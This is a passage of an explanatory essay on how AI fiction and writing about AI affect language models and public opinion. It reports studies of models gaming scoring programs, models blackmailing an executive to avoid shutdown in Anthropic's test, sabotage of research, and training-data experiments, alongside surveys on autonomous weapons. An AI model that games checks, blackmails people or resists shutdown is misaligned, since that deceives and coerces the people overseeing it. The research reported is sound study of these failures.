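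How often o3 cheated like this depended heavily on the test. The researchers caught it in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on a smaller collection where it could usually read the whole scoring program.

### Honest mistakes

Some cases in the same material look more like confusion. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that it could find stored answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. The researchers counted this as gaming, with some hesitation. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left that task out of one of its counts.

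Researchers can study misunderstanding more cleanly by giving an agent an incomplete order on purpose. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested coding agents on real requests to fix software faults, with some of the details removed. In some runs, an agent could question a simulated user who had the full request. The agents did considerably better when they asked questions, but they seldom asked unless the researchers encouraged them to, and they had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones.

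Like Speedy in "Runaround", these agents were trying to do what the user wanted but didn't know enough to do it. One more sentence from the user could correct them. An extra sentence would have helped o3 little, because it could already describe what the user wanted and cheated anyway.

Recent evidence therefore shows most clearly the last of the four ways an order can go wrong, in which a machine understands the request but its training has pushed it harder towards something else. The July agents wrote down the limits of their task before breaking them. This doesn't show that it is the most common failure, because researchers looking for gaming build tests with a loophole and watch what the model does with it. When an agent misunderstands a vague request, it hands in the wrong work, and its user will probably treat that as an ordinary error.

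## Evil-AI stories in the training data of AI models

OpenAI suspects that its agents learned some of their cheating from training that rewarded it. Anthropic investigated a different kind of misbehaviour in its Claude models and attributed it mostly to the text that a model learns from before it is trained to be an assistant. That text includes decades of stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

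Turner (2025) had raised this suspicion about a year earlier in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warning that writing about disobedient AI might help produce it and calling for experiments. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

### How a model learns what to expect of an AI

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting each next word of a text and adjusting when it is wrong. Suppose a story has just revealed that the crew plan to disconnect the ship's computer. The model will predict the next sentence better if it has learned how computers in such stories usually react.

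Fiction can also affect a model's predictions about other kinds of writing. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two copies of BERT, an early language model, each trained on 2 billion words. One copy learned only from Wikipedia articles, while the other learned from both Wikipedia and novels. The Wikipedia-only copy was better overall at predicting words in new Wikipedia articles, but the copy trained on novels as well did better on words such as "you" and "could".

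Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. The model mostly follows their examples in situations they cover well, but in other situations it may act the way its earlier training text suggests an AI would.

### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplace scenarios. In the best-known one, the model manages email for a company called Summit Bridge. The emails it reads show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

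Anthropic designed the situation to be dramatic. A member of its alignment team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", above all policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had a goal, a deadline and a ready-made threat, so the 96% blackmail rate does not show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic says it has never seen blackmail in ordinary use.

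In their written reasoning, the models seem to be misreading an order more than rebelling. In one version, the model has instructions to serve American interests, and it writes that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". Like HAL, it puts the mission ahead of people. It also writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail", so it understands what it is doing.

### Anthropic's explanation

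On 8 May 2026, Anthropic published a short explanation for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, and a longer technical version. *Teaching Claude why* considers two possible causes: either later training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pre-trained model and later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety examples it used to train Claude 4 were conversations, and they taught the model little about how to behave when in charge of an email account.

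The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), gives most of the evidence. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved fairly often under its own name, and much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The researchers think the model was treating the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acting as it expected the AI in such a story to act.

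They also generated stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail. A model trained on these stories before it was taught to chat misbehaved less. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (the written principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow), lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories contributed to this drop, since adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

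In another experiment, which used no such stories, researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which it resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This helped surprisingly little. Training helped far more when the answers also explained why the model was resisting. The material that worked best for its size, which the researchers call "difficult advice", put the user rather than Claude in the ethical dilemma and had Claude advise them.

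| Training material | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional documents and stories of well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasons | 22% | 3% |
| Difficult advice | 22% | about 1% |

The table shows that a model can stop blackmailing people without being trained on fiction meant to improve its behavior. It doesn't show that advice works better than stories, because the first row gives the blackmail rate and the other rows give an average over three tests.

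A short run of safety training on a smaller model lowered its rate of misbehaviour slightly and then had no further effect, which suggests that this kind of training wasn't causing the problem. But Claude also learns from large amounts of coding and other work that is scored automatically. Because the run concentrated on safety, it can't show whether that training contributed, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the rest.

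### Why the cure doesn't identify the cause

Good stories in the training data could reduce blackmail by AI models whether or not bad stories had caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Suppose a model has read 100 passages in which a character knows a damaging secret about someone who threatens them, and in 60 of these the character uses it for blackmail. These figures are invented. If the model copies those proportions, it will blackmail 60% of the time. If it also reads 200 passages in which an AI in that position doesn't resort to blackmail, the rate falls to 60 out of 300, or 20%. The rate falls by the same amount whether the original 60 blackmailers were robots or people in crime novels and court reports. Real models don't keep a tally like this, but a fall from 65% to 19% likewise doesn't show where the 65% came from.

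The experiment with names has a similar weakness. It shows that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on the name "Claude", but it can't show what behaviour the model falls back on without that name, or where the model learned that behaviour.

Anthropic's own wording is fairly careful. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X. Such text also includes news reports, forum arguments and research papers on AI risk. To isolate the effect of fiction, Anthropic would have had to train one model with the research papers but without the evil-robot stories, and another with the stories but without the papers, and it trained neither.

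### Changing what a model reads about AI

The closest experiment comes from outside the company. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a word list to filter out discussion of AI and of hostile machines such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

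Each model then answered two sets of questions in which an AI could take a proper action or a tempting improper one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations from the first set only. The table gives the share of improper choices. Its last column shows results for the first set after the models were trained to act as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

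| What the model read about AI | First set | Second set | First set, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The second row is the best evidence so far that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter flagged both fiction and nonfiction, more than 9% of the training text in total, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from each. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because every run was expensive, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

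Adding bad examples had a weaker and stranger effect. The model trained on them chose improperly 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. After assistant training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. A model that saw the bad examples only in the last 1% of pre-training chose improperly 74% of the time, and still did so 43% of the time after assistant training.

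In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote thousands of old books to include a kind and reliable AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained an AI companion. Training on these stories alone worked much less well than training on short documents about AIs facing choices like those in the test. The researchers suggest this is because most of the words in fiction describe plot and scenery. If so, stories about evil robots should also have less influence, though nobody tested that directly.

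### Whether later training washes it out

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a much more capable model, one resembling its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model, trained with extra documents about good AIs, extra documents about bad AIs, or neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In conversations and longer tasks, the differences between the good-AI and bad-AI versions mostly disappeared.

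OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail test. The model given documents about good AIs behaved better than the one given documents about bad AIs, but both did better than the model given no extra documents, so even the documents about bad AIs seem to have made blackmail rarer. OpenAI has no firm explanation. The documents may have made the subject more prominent to the model, or helped it recognise that it was being tested.

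The critics at the AI Futures Project expected later training to outweigh the influence of such stories. They have a stake in the question because they wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control, and some readers told them that publishing it could bring about what it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. It cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model was trained on fake reports that Claude constantly games its tests. The model then gamed tests more often, but ordinary further training largely removed the effect. The critics also think that one more story makes little difference, and that a company worried about such text can leave it out of the training data.

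This is a good argument about situations that later training covers. In a comment under the article, a reader objected that a model may still fall back on characters from its training data in unfamiliar situations, which is close to what Anthropic later concluded about the email account. Both could be right, in which case pre-training would matter mainly in situations that later training had missed, and developers could train for those once they had found them.

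Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Such a score is weak evidence of good character in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

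### SciFi-Benchmark

A model trained on stories about Skynet has also been trained on what people think of Skynet. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked in *SciFi-Benchmark* whether robots run by current models would make the same choices as the machines in fiction. Two of them work at Google DeepMind, and the third splits his time between DeepMind and Princeton.

Researchers had a language model list films, series, novels and science books in which a machine makes an ethical decision, which produced 824 titles. The model recalled each decision from memory, without being given the works, then described the situation in general terms and made up better and worse alternatives. In a question based on *WALL-E*, a robot that has spent centuries compacting rubbish finds a green shoot in an old boot and has to decide what to do with it.

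This produced 9,056 questions. Three people rated the answers to 51 of these questions, which came from six works including *The Terminator*, *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". They agreed unanimously on 189 answers, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same 189. The researchers gave Gemini written rules in some runs, and in others they also told it to swap good and bad.

| Who or what decided | Agreement with the raters | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
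|---|---|---|
| Machines in the fiction | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini, told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, which it had amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% is 31 more answers out of 189, and the rules may not explain all of it. With rules, Gemini had to check whether an answer broke them, which is usually easier than judging whether an answer was desirable, as it had to do without rules. Every set of rules in the main results, even one that was a single sentence, scored about 90% or more.

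Rules helped more clearly against sabotage. A model that has swapped good and bad will misjudge what is best for humanity, but it can still detect whether a robot has left a fenced area. The rules that best withstood sabotage were more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so few people would check them. Some of the raw rules also reflected the plots they came from. One based on *R.U.R.* allowed a robot to start violence against humans in immediate self-defence, until Gemini amended it to forbid self-defence that puts a human at any risk.

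Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common was misinterpreting directives, at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6% and conflicting goals at 11.9%. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. By this count, misread orders are far more common in science fiction than its reputation suggests. However, the labels depend on the model's memory of the works, which is unreliable on this point. In one question, it wrote that Skynet launched its missiles to protect the planet. In the film Skynet is protecting itself, so the error makes a rebellion look like a misread order.

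Because Gemini usually picked the answer people wanted, the researchers conclude that misinterpreting directives is not a realistic fault in modern AI. That is plausible for crude misunderstandings like those of Sheckley's watchbirds. They also argue that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to respond to a request for paperclips by turning the world into them, but their evidence doesn't show this. The benchmark has models judge actions, whereas the blackmail test lets them act. Like OpenAI's July agents, the models that resorted to blackmail did so even though they could say what they were doing.

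### What the newspapers made of it

The press mostly reported Anthropic's phrase "internet text" as science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) did so in its headline, though the article quotes the wider wording. In Poland, GeekWeek's *Powtórka z Odysei Kosmicznej?* blamed science fiction films and described AI as taking on the role of a rebel. The Next Web added Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL. These are reasonable guesses about what the training data contains, but Anthropic did not test them. The Next Web also warned that the explanation might be incomplete.

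Rogelberg (2026), in *'Maybe me too'*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to the finding by asking whether it was Eliezer Yudkowsky's fault, and then added himself. Yudkowsky has spent years warning about superintelligent machines. Musk was joking, at least in part, but "internet text" includes non-fiction warnings as well as novels.

By November, accounts of the research had become even less accurate. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) writes that people have told AI models thousands of "scary bedtime stories", and he presents Anthropic's work as a defence against users who disguise a harmful request as make-believe. Such requests are a real problem, but nobody disguised one in the blackmail test. Anthropic thinks Claude took the situation for a story without any prompting.

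Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues the opposite, that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. If Anthropic is even partly right, that distinction is too sharp, because the models learned from the stories.

These experiments give the public little reason to fear the stories. They suggest only that writing of every kind about AI can shift how a model behaves in areas where it has had little later training. Developers choose both the training data and the training that follows, so the responsibility is theirs, and asking novelists to write nicer robots would be an indirect way to fix a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding examples of AI behaving well than by removing everything about AI.

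The coverage has made newer models harder to test, because their training data may well include many accounts of Kyle Johnson's affair. A model that recognises him may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pre-training predates the blackmail study and so could not have included coverage of it.

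## What surveys and experiments show about the effect of the stories

Tice and colleagues could remove most of the writing about AI from a language model's training data and see what changed. Researchers can't do the same with people, so to learn how *The Terminator* has affected public opinion, they have to question people who have already seen it or at least heard jokes about it.

### Why influence is hard to measure

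Comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't can give a misleading picture of the films' effect, because people choose what they watch, and those who choose science fiction probably liked technology to begin with. Suppose that, without films about AI, 60% of today's fans and 40% of everyone else would support the technology, and that the films lower support among fans by 10 points (these figures are invented). A survey would then find 50% support among fans and 40% among the rest, and the films would seem to have increased support for AI when they had reduced it.

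Film images also reach people who never saw the films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) quote a student in Budapest who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If jokes and headlines lower support among non-viewers by the same 10 points, the survey will show 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. The gap would have been the same without any films, so the comparison misses the effect completely.

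Experiments avoid the problem that people choose which films they watch, because the researchers decide at random who sees what. But a picture in a short survey is a poor substitute for thirty years of films. Priming, which means reminding people of a film before asking them a question, can also miss the film's effect. Someone who already thinks of *The Terminator* whenever a robot weapon comes up won't change her answer when a researcher mentions it, however much the film has affected her.

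People who talk about the influence of science fiction may mean different things. Stories might make people more afraid of AI, change what they want governments to do about it, or only supply the words and pictures they use to think about it, without changing their opinions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can think of Skynet at every mention of AI and still want more public money for AI research.

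### The name "killer robots" and a reminder of the films

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, critics accused it of using its name to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, who also interviewed the campaigners for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, tested the accusation that year in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She asked them about letting machines choose targets, using the term "autonomous weapons" for half of them and "killer robots" for the other half. In another question, she compared dry military language with the phrase "lethal robots", which makes the machines sound more like soldiers than equipment.

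The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported a campaign for a ban, whether or not the question used the campaign's name. With 500 people in each half of the sample, chance can produce a gap of about six points, so Carpenter's test rules out a large effect but not a small one. The name might also frighten some people and strike others as silly, and these effects could cancel out.

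In an experiment published in 2018, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority, Carpenter and Kevin Young repeated the comparison and added a question about films. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample saw the list before the questions about autonomous weapons and half saw it afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about films when they answered those questions.

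Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they had gone through the list first. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern.

The greater opposition among fans could reflect the kind of people who become fans. Their response to the reminder is better evidence of the stories' effect, because the reminder was given to people at random. But it was much stronger for people who ticked fifteen films than for those who ticked none and were mostly reminded that they don't like such films. Carpenter and Young call the effect on fans strong but give no figure for it in their summary. The result also needs repeating, because it appeared in only one part of a sample of 1,000.

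Devoted science fiction fans are too few to explain the public's opposition to autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports that about 55% of American adults opposed these weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey. If devoted fans were 10% of the population (an invented figure) and all of them were opposed, they would account for 10 of those 55 percentage points. To make up the other 45, half of the remaining 90% of people would also have to be opposed.

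Fiction can shift political attitudes in other areas. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not make people trust politics less. The lack of a general effect in Carpenter and Young's experiment therefore doesn't show that fiction never matters politically, only that an effect can't be assumed from a story's plot.

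### Support for AI in general

Film images had a similarly limited effect on opinions of AI as a whole. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both claims, and some read neither.

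The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, another saw two friendly-looking robots, a third saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film, and the fourth saw no pictures. Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 for strong opposition to AI to 4 for strong support.

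Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text, 2.41 among those who read the frightening text, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the two texts was statistically significant. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening text, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text.

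That gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the effect. There were 16 groups of about 120 people each, and even if no text or picture had any effect, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3. The two groups at the extremes are the ones anybody would have predicted, so the effect is probably real. But everything the researchers varied explained only about 2% of the differences between people's scores. The frightening text also already summarized the plot of *The Terminator*, so the picture of Skynet reinforced a sentence about the end of humanity.

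Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same people again about six months later, and 1,205 responded. They could then test whether people who watched more science fiction changed their minds more, after allowing for their views in March. Fans may differ from other people from the start, so this adjustment helps avoid mistaking a difference that already existed in March for a change by September.

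The study found no overall effect. People who watched science fiction nearly every day ended up about 0.06 of a point more favourable to AI than people who seldom watched it. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 0.12 less favourable to 0.24 more favourable. This is fairly strong evidence that watching science fiction did not turn Americans against AI over the six months of the study, but it is little guide to how films they saw as children affected them.

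The researchers did find differences among people who followed technology news or talked about technology a lot. The table shows their model's predicted support for AI in the second survey, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| Respondents | Seldom watch science fiction | Watch it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
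| Talk about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that technology news, which was mostly positive, made the films' villains look far-fetched, while conversation focused on the villains because they are more fun to talk about. That is plausible, but they didn't record what anyone said. The large gaps in the table are also for rather unusual people, such as those in the last row, who talk about technology almost daily but hardly ever follow news about it. For people who do both, the two effects work in opposite directions, and by the model's figures regular viewers would be only about 0.2 of a point less favourable than non-viewers. Adding these combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences in opinion.

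This result seems to conflict with Carpenter and Young's finding that heavy viewers are more opposed to autonomous weapons. Brewer and colleagues' study is better designed to judge the effect of viewing because it followed the same people over time. But it asked about AI in general, and a person can consistently like chatbots and dislike armed AI.

Unlike these researchers, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people films. Their study, *Meaning Through Fiction*, included only 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory gets a robot carer that is supposed to improve his health. The robot helps him plan burglaries because the hobby does him good. The other 27 watched a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine.

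Students who had seen the robot film rated their understanding of what such robots are for a full point higher on a five-point scale. Their willingness to use one, or to get one for a relative, was 0.16 of a point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two weeks later the results were much the same.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue for an indirect favourable effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a score 0.38 of a point higher for how well students felt such robots fitted their own lives, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 of a point more willingness. Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect on willingness of 0.30 of a point. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film. The other two links are correlations between answers on one questionnaire, and students who already liked robots may have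 given high marks throughout. The researchers also admit that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off.

Randomly assigning people to watch a whole film is the best design in this group, but 56 participants are too few to settle much. The results are consistent with the film raising willingness by more than half a point or lowering it by a third of a point. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film, and none of these studies randomly assigned people to watch all of *The Terminator*.

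### The words and pictures people think in

The stories' influence on how people picture AI is easier to find. In their first survey, Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Of the 1,936 respondents, only 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet and ten named HAL or *2001*, while 554 mentioned robots. Some of the robot answers may also reflect films, since most AI in use in 2020 had no body, but a one-word reply doesn't show where it came from.

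People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others with similar backgrounds and habits. People who mentioned dangers, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the end of the world, scored about a quarter of a point lower on support. So a person can think first of a film without any visible effect on their opinion of AI.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

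Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it. About a third used a title as shorthand, including one student who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked to describe a bad future.

The good futures were much less developed. Students described better hospitals, robots that did the washing-up and houses that obeyed spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of stories about good futures. They worry that people who can't picture a good future won't be able to argue for one.

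Their interviews can't establish that cause, because disasters may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. One student made a similar point, saying that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. To test the explanation, the researchers would have needed to ask for good and bad futures of something that films mostly ignore, such as dentistry. They also asked for "a very negative future", which invites a film plot more than Brewer and colleagues' question did. That probably explains part of the gap between 50 of the 60 students and 11% of American adults.

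The students could imagine the disasters in films, but they mostly thought that these exaggerated real problems and that anything so extreme was a century or two away. Six called science fiction completely unrealistic, and two highly realistic. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films relentlessly gloomy. Students in the later interviews relied less on films, because by then they had used ChatGPT and could extrapolate from that.

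Vicsek and Pinter also see a danger that viewers who have learnt to dismiss Skynet may dismiss a genuine problem because it sounds like the films. This worry seems reasonable, but the effect would be hard to detect in surveys that measure only whether people are afraid.

### How the scenario changes opinions of weapons

Survey results on autonomous weapons vary widely with the information respondents are given. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios and found that opposition weakened substantially when the weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives.

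Carpenter objected to the method in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Apart from the neutral version, she wrote, Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. She argued that he would have objected if she had described weapons that malfunctioned, turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She thought a question with no scenario was the best guide to what the public believes. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had set out to learn how political arguments might change opinion, rather than to measure opinion without them.

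Horowitz's design is better for showing that opinions can change, and Carpenter's for showing where they start. But Millar and Moon argue in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that people who know nothing about autonomous weapons will answer a plain question by drawing on popular images of killer robots, an effect they call "Terminator Bias". Adding a scenario doesn't necessarily fix this. They imagine asking whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Someone who doesn't know what a phased cyclotron is can still say yes, because the question is really about terrorism.

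Millar and Moon propose Terminator Bias as a risk but don't measure it. Carpenter and Young's results suggest that the bias is small, since few of their respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their answers. Without those explanations, the lack of an effect from reminders could mean that everybody already had *The Terminator* in mind.

Rosendorf and colleagues tested a more specific reason for opposition, the belief that machines will hit the wrong people. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone flown by a remote pilot or one that chose its own target. Some respondents read a comparison of how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents, and others read nothing about these errors. The first figure in the table comes from the study, and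 the others are approximations based on its odds ratios.

| What respondents read about mistakes | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones make them equally often | about 13% |
| The piloted drone makes them somewhat more often | about 61% |
| The piloted drone makes them much more often | about 66% |

In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version without figures and guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the piloted drone. People evidently assume that the machine is worse at telling civilians from fighters, but correcting that assumption changed few minds, since about 87% still wanted a pilot when the risks were equal.

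A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone by nearly 50 points. Respondents had to choose one drone or the other, so a slight preference for a human pilot counted as much as an absolute refusal. Many of the 87% who chose the human-piloted drone must therefore have had only a slight preference rather than a deep objection to machines that kill. About a third of respondents still rejected the autonomous drone when it was much less likely to kill civilians, and they are the most likely to object on principle.

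Real armies seldom have such figures, and a single error rate would have misled the Patriot crews of 2003. The experiment shows what people would want if they knew and believed the figures.

### A moral objection that needs no film

People can object to autonomous weapons without having seen a robot film. They may think that a person should decide whether another person dies, or that someone should be answerable afterwards. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, about 66% of those who opposed the weapons said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", and 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Respondents in the drone experiment made similar points. One wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't."

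In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that serving troops opposed them most. These groups have better sources of information about weapons than films. But a representative sample of 1,000 adults contains only a handful of serving troops, so the result for them is weak.

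A much larger survey gives the moral explanation only partial support. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos question 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

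That last system had the lowest rating in every country, but only the British average, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. People were generally willing to accept the other uses, including AI that identifies targets for air strikes.

The researchers also asked whether people thought AI was good for society, whether they thought it was risky, and whether they objected on principle to machines making lethal decisions. The table shows how strongly each belief was associated with support for military AI. Zero means no association, and a negative number means that people who held the belief more strongly were less supportive.

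| Belief | Support for all six uses | Support for the fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Machines should not make lethal decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Moral objection to lethal autonomous weapons matters for the weapon described and hardly at all for the other systems. Even for that weapon, the link is surprisingly weak, given that one of the statements used to measure moral objection was that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. This may be because the system was described as defending against "enemy units", which could be other machines. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have produced a stronger link.

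The positive figures for risk mean that people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The questions on risk covered job losses, the manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. The result is a problem for the idea that frightening stories create opposition to these weapons. The researchers suggest that some people see a powerful technology and want their own side to have it, which is roughly how Reynolds thought talk of Terminators could backfire.

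A more mundane explanation is that some respondents rate almost any statement highly. That would also help explain another unexpected result, that confidence in international rules was correlated with support for military AI. If they did, this habit would also have hidden part of the moral objection. The survey results can't establish which explanation is right, but they do show that fear of AI and opposition to military AI are separate.

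On the evidence so far, moral objections and doubts about reliability explain opposition to autonomous weapons better than films do. Some of that evidence is people's own account of their reasons, which is no more trustworthy here than it was for the campaigners. Films may also have helped to teach some people the moral objection. But Carpenter's changes of wording and Carpenter and Young's reminder didn't depend on people knowing their own reasons, and neither had a general effect.

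Jungherr and colleagues finished their survey before the strike on the school at Minab in February and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. These real events got far more news coverage than most films do, and either could have changed opinions more than another reminder of Skynet would.

### Misread orders and rebellion

None of these studies separates the fear that a machine will misread its orders from the fear that it will rebel. Bingaman and colleagues showed two film villains, both rebels, but the accompanying text about the end of humanity leaves out how it would happen. Brewer and colleagues grouped answers about the end of the world and about machines taking over into one category. Jungherr and colleagues asked about loss of control, which could mean either.

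Rosendorf and colleagues come closest, because a drone that mistakes a civilian for an insurgent has misjudged its situation. They didn't test a drone that turned on its owners, so they can't say which prospect bothers people more. Respondents who preferred the piloted drone often said it was because a computer would confuse civilians with fighters. The students in Budapest, by contrast, imagined worst futures with uprisings and machine dictatorships. One student described people sitting at home with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*, which is close to the future in "With Folded Hands".

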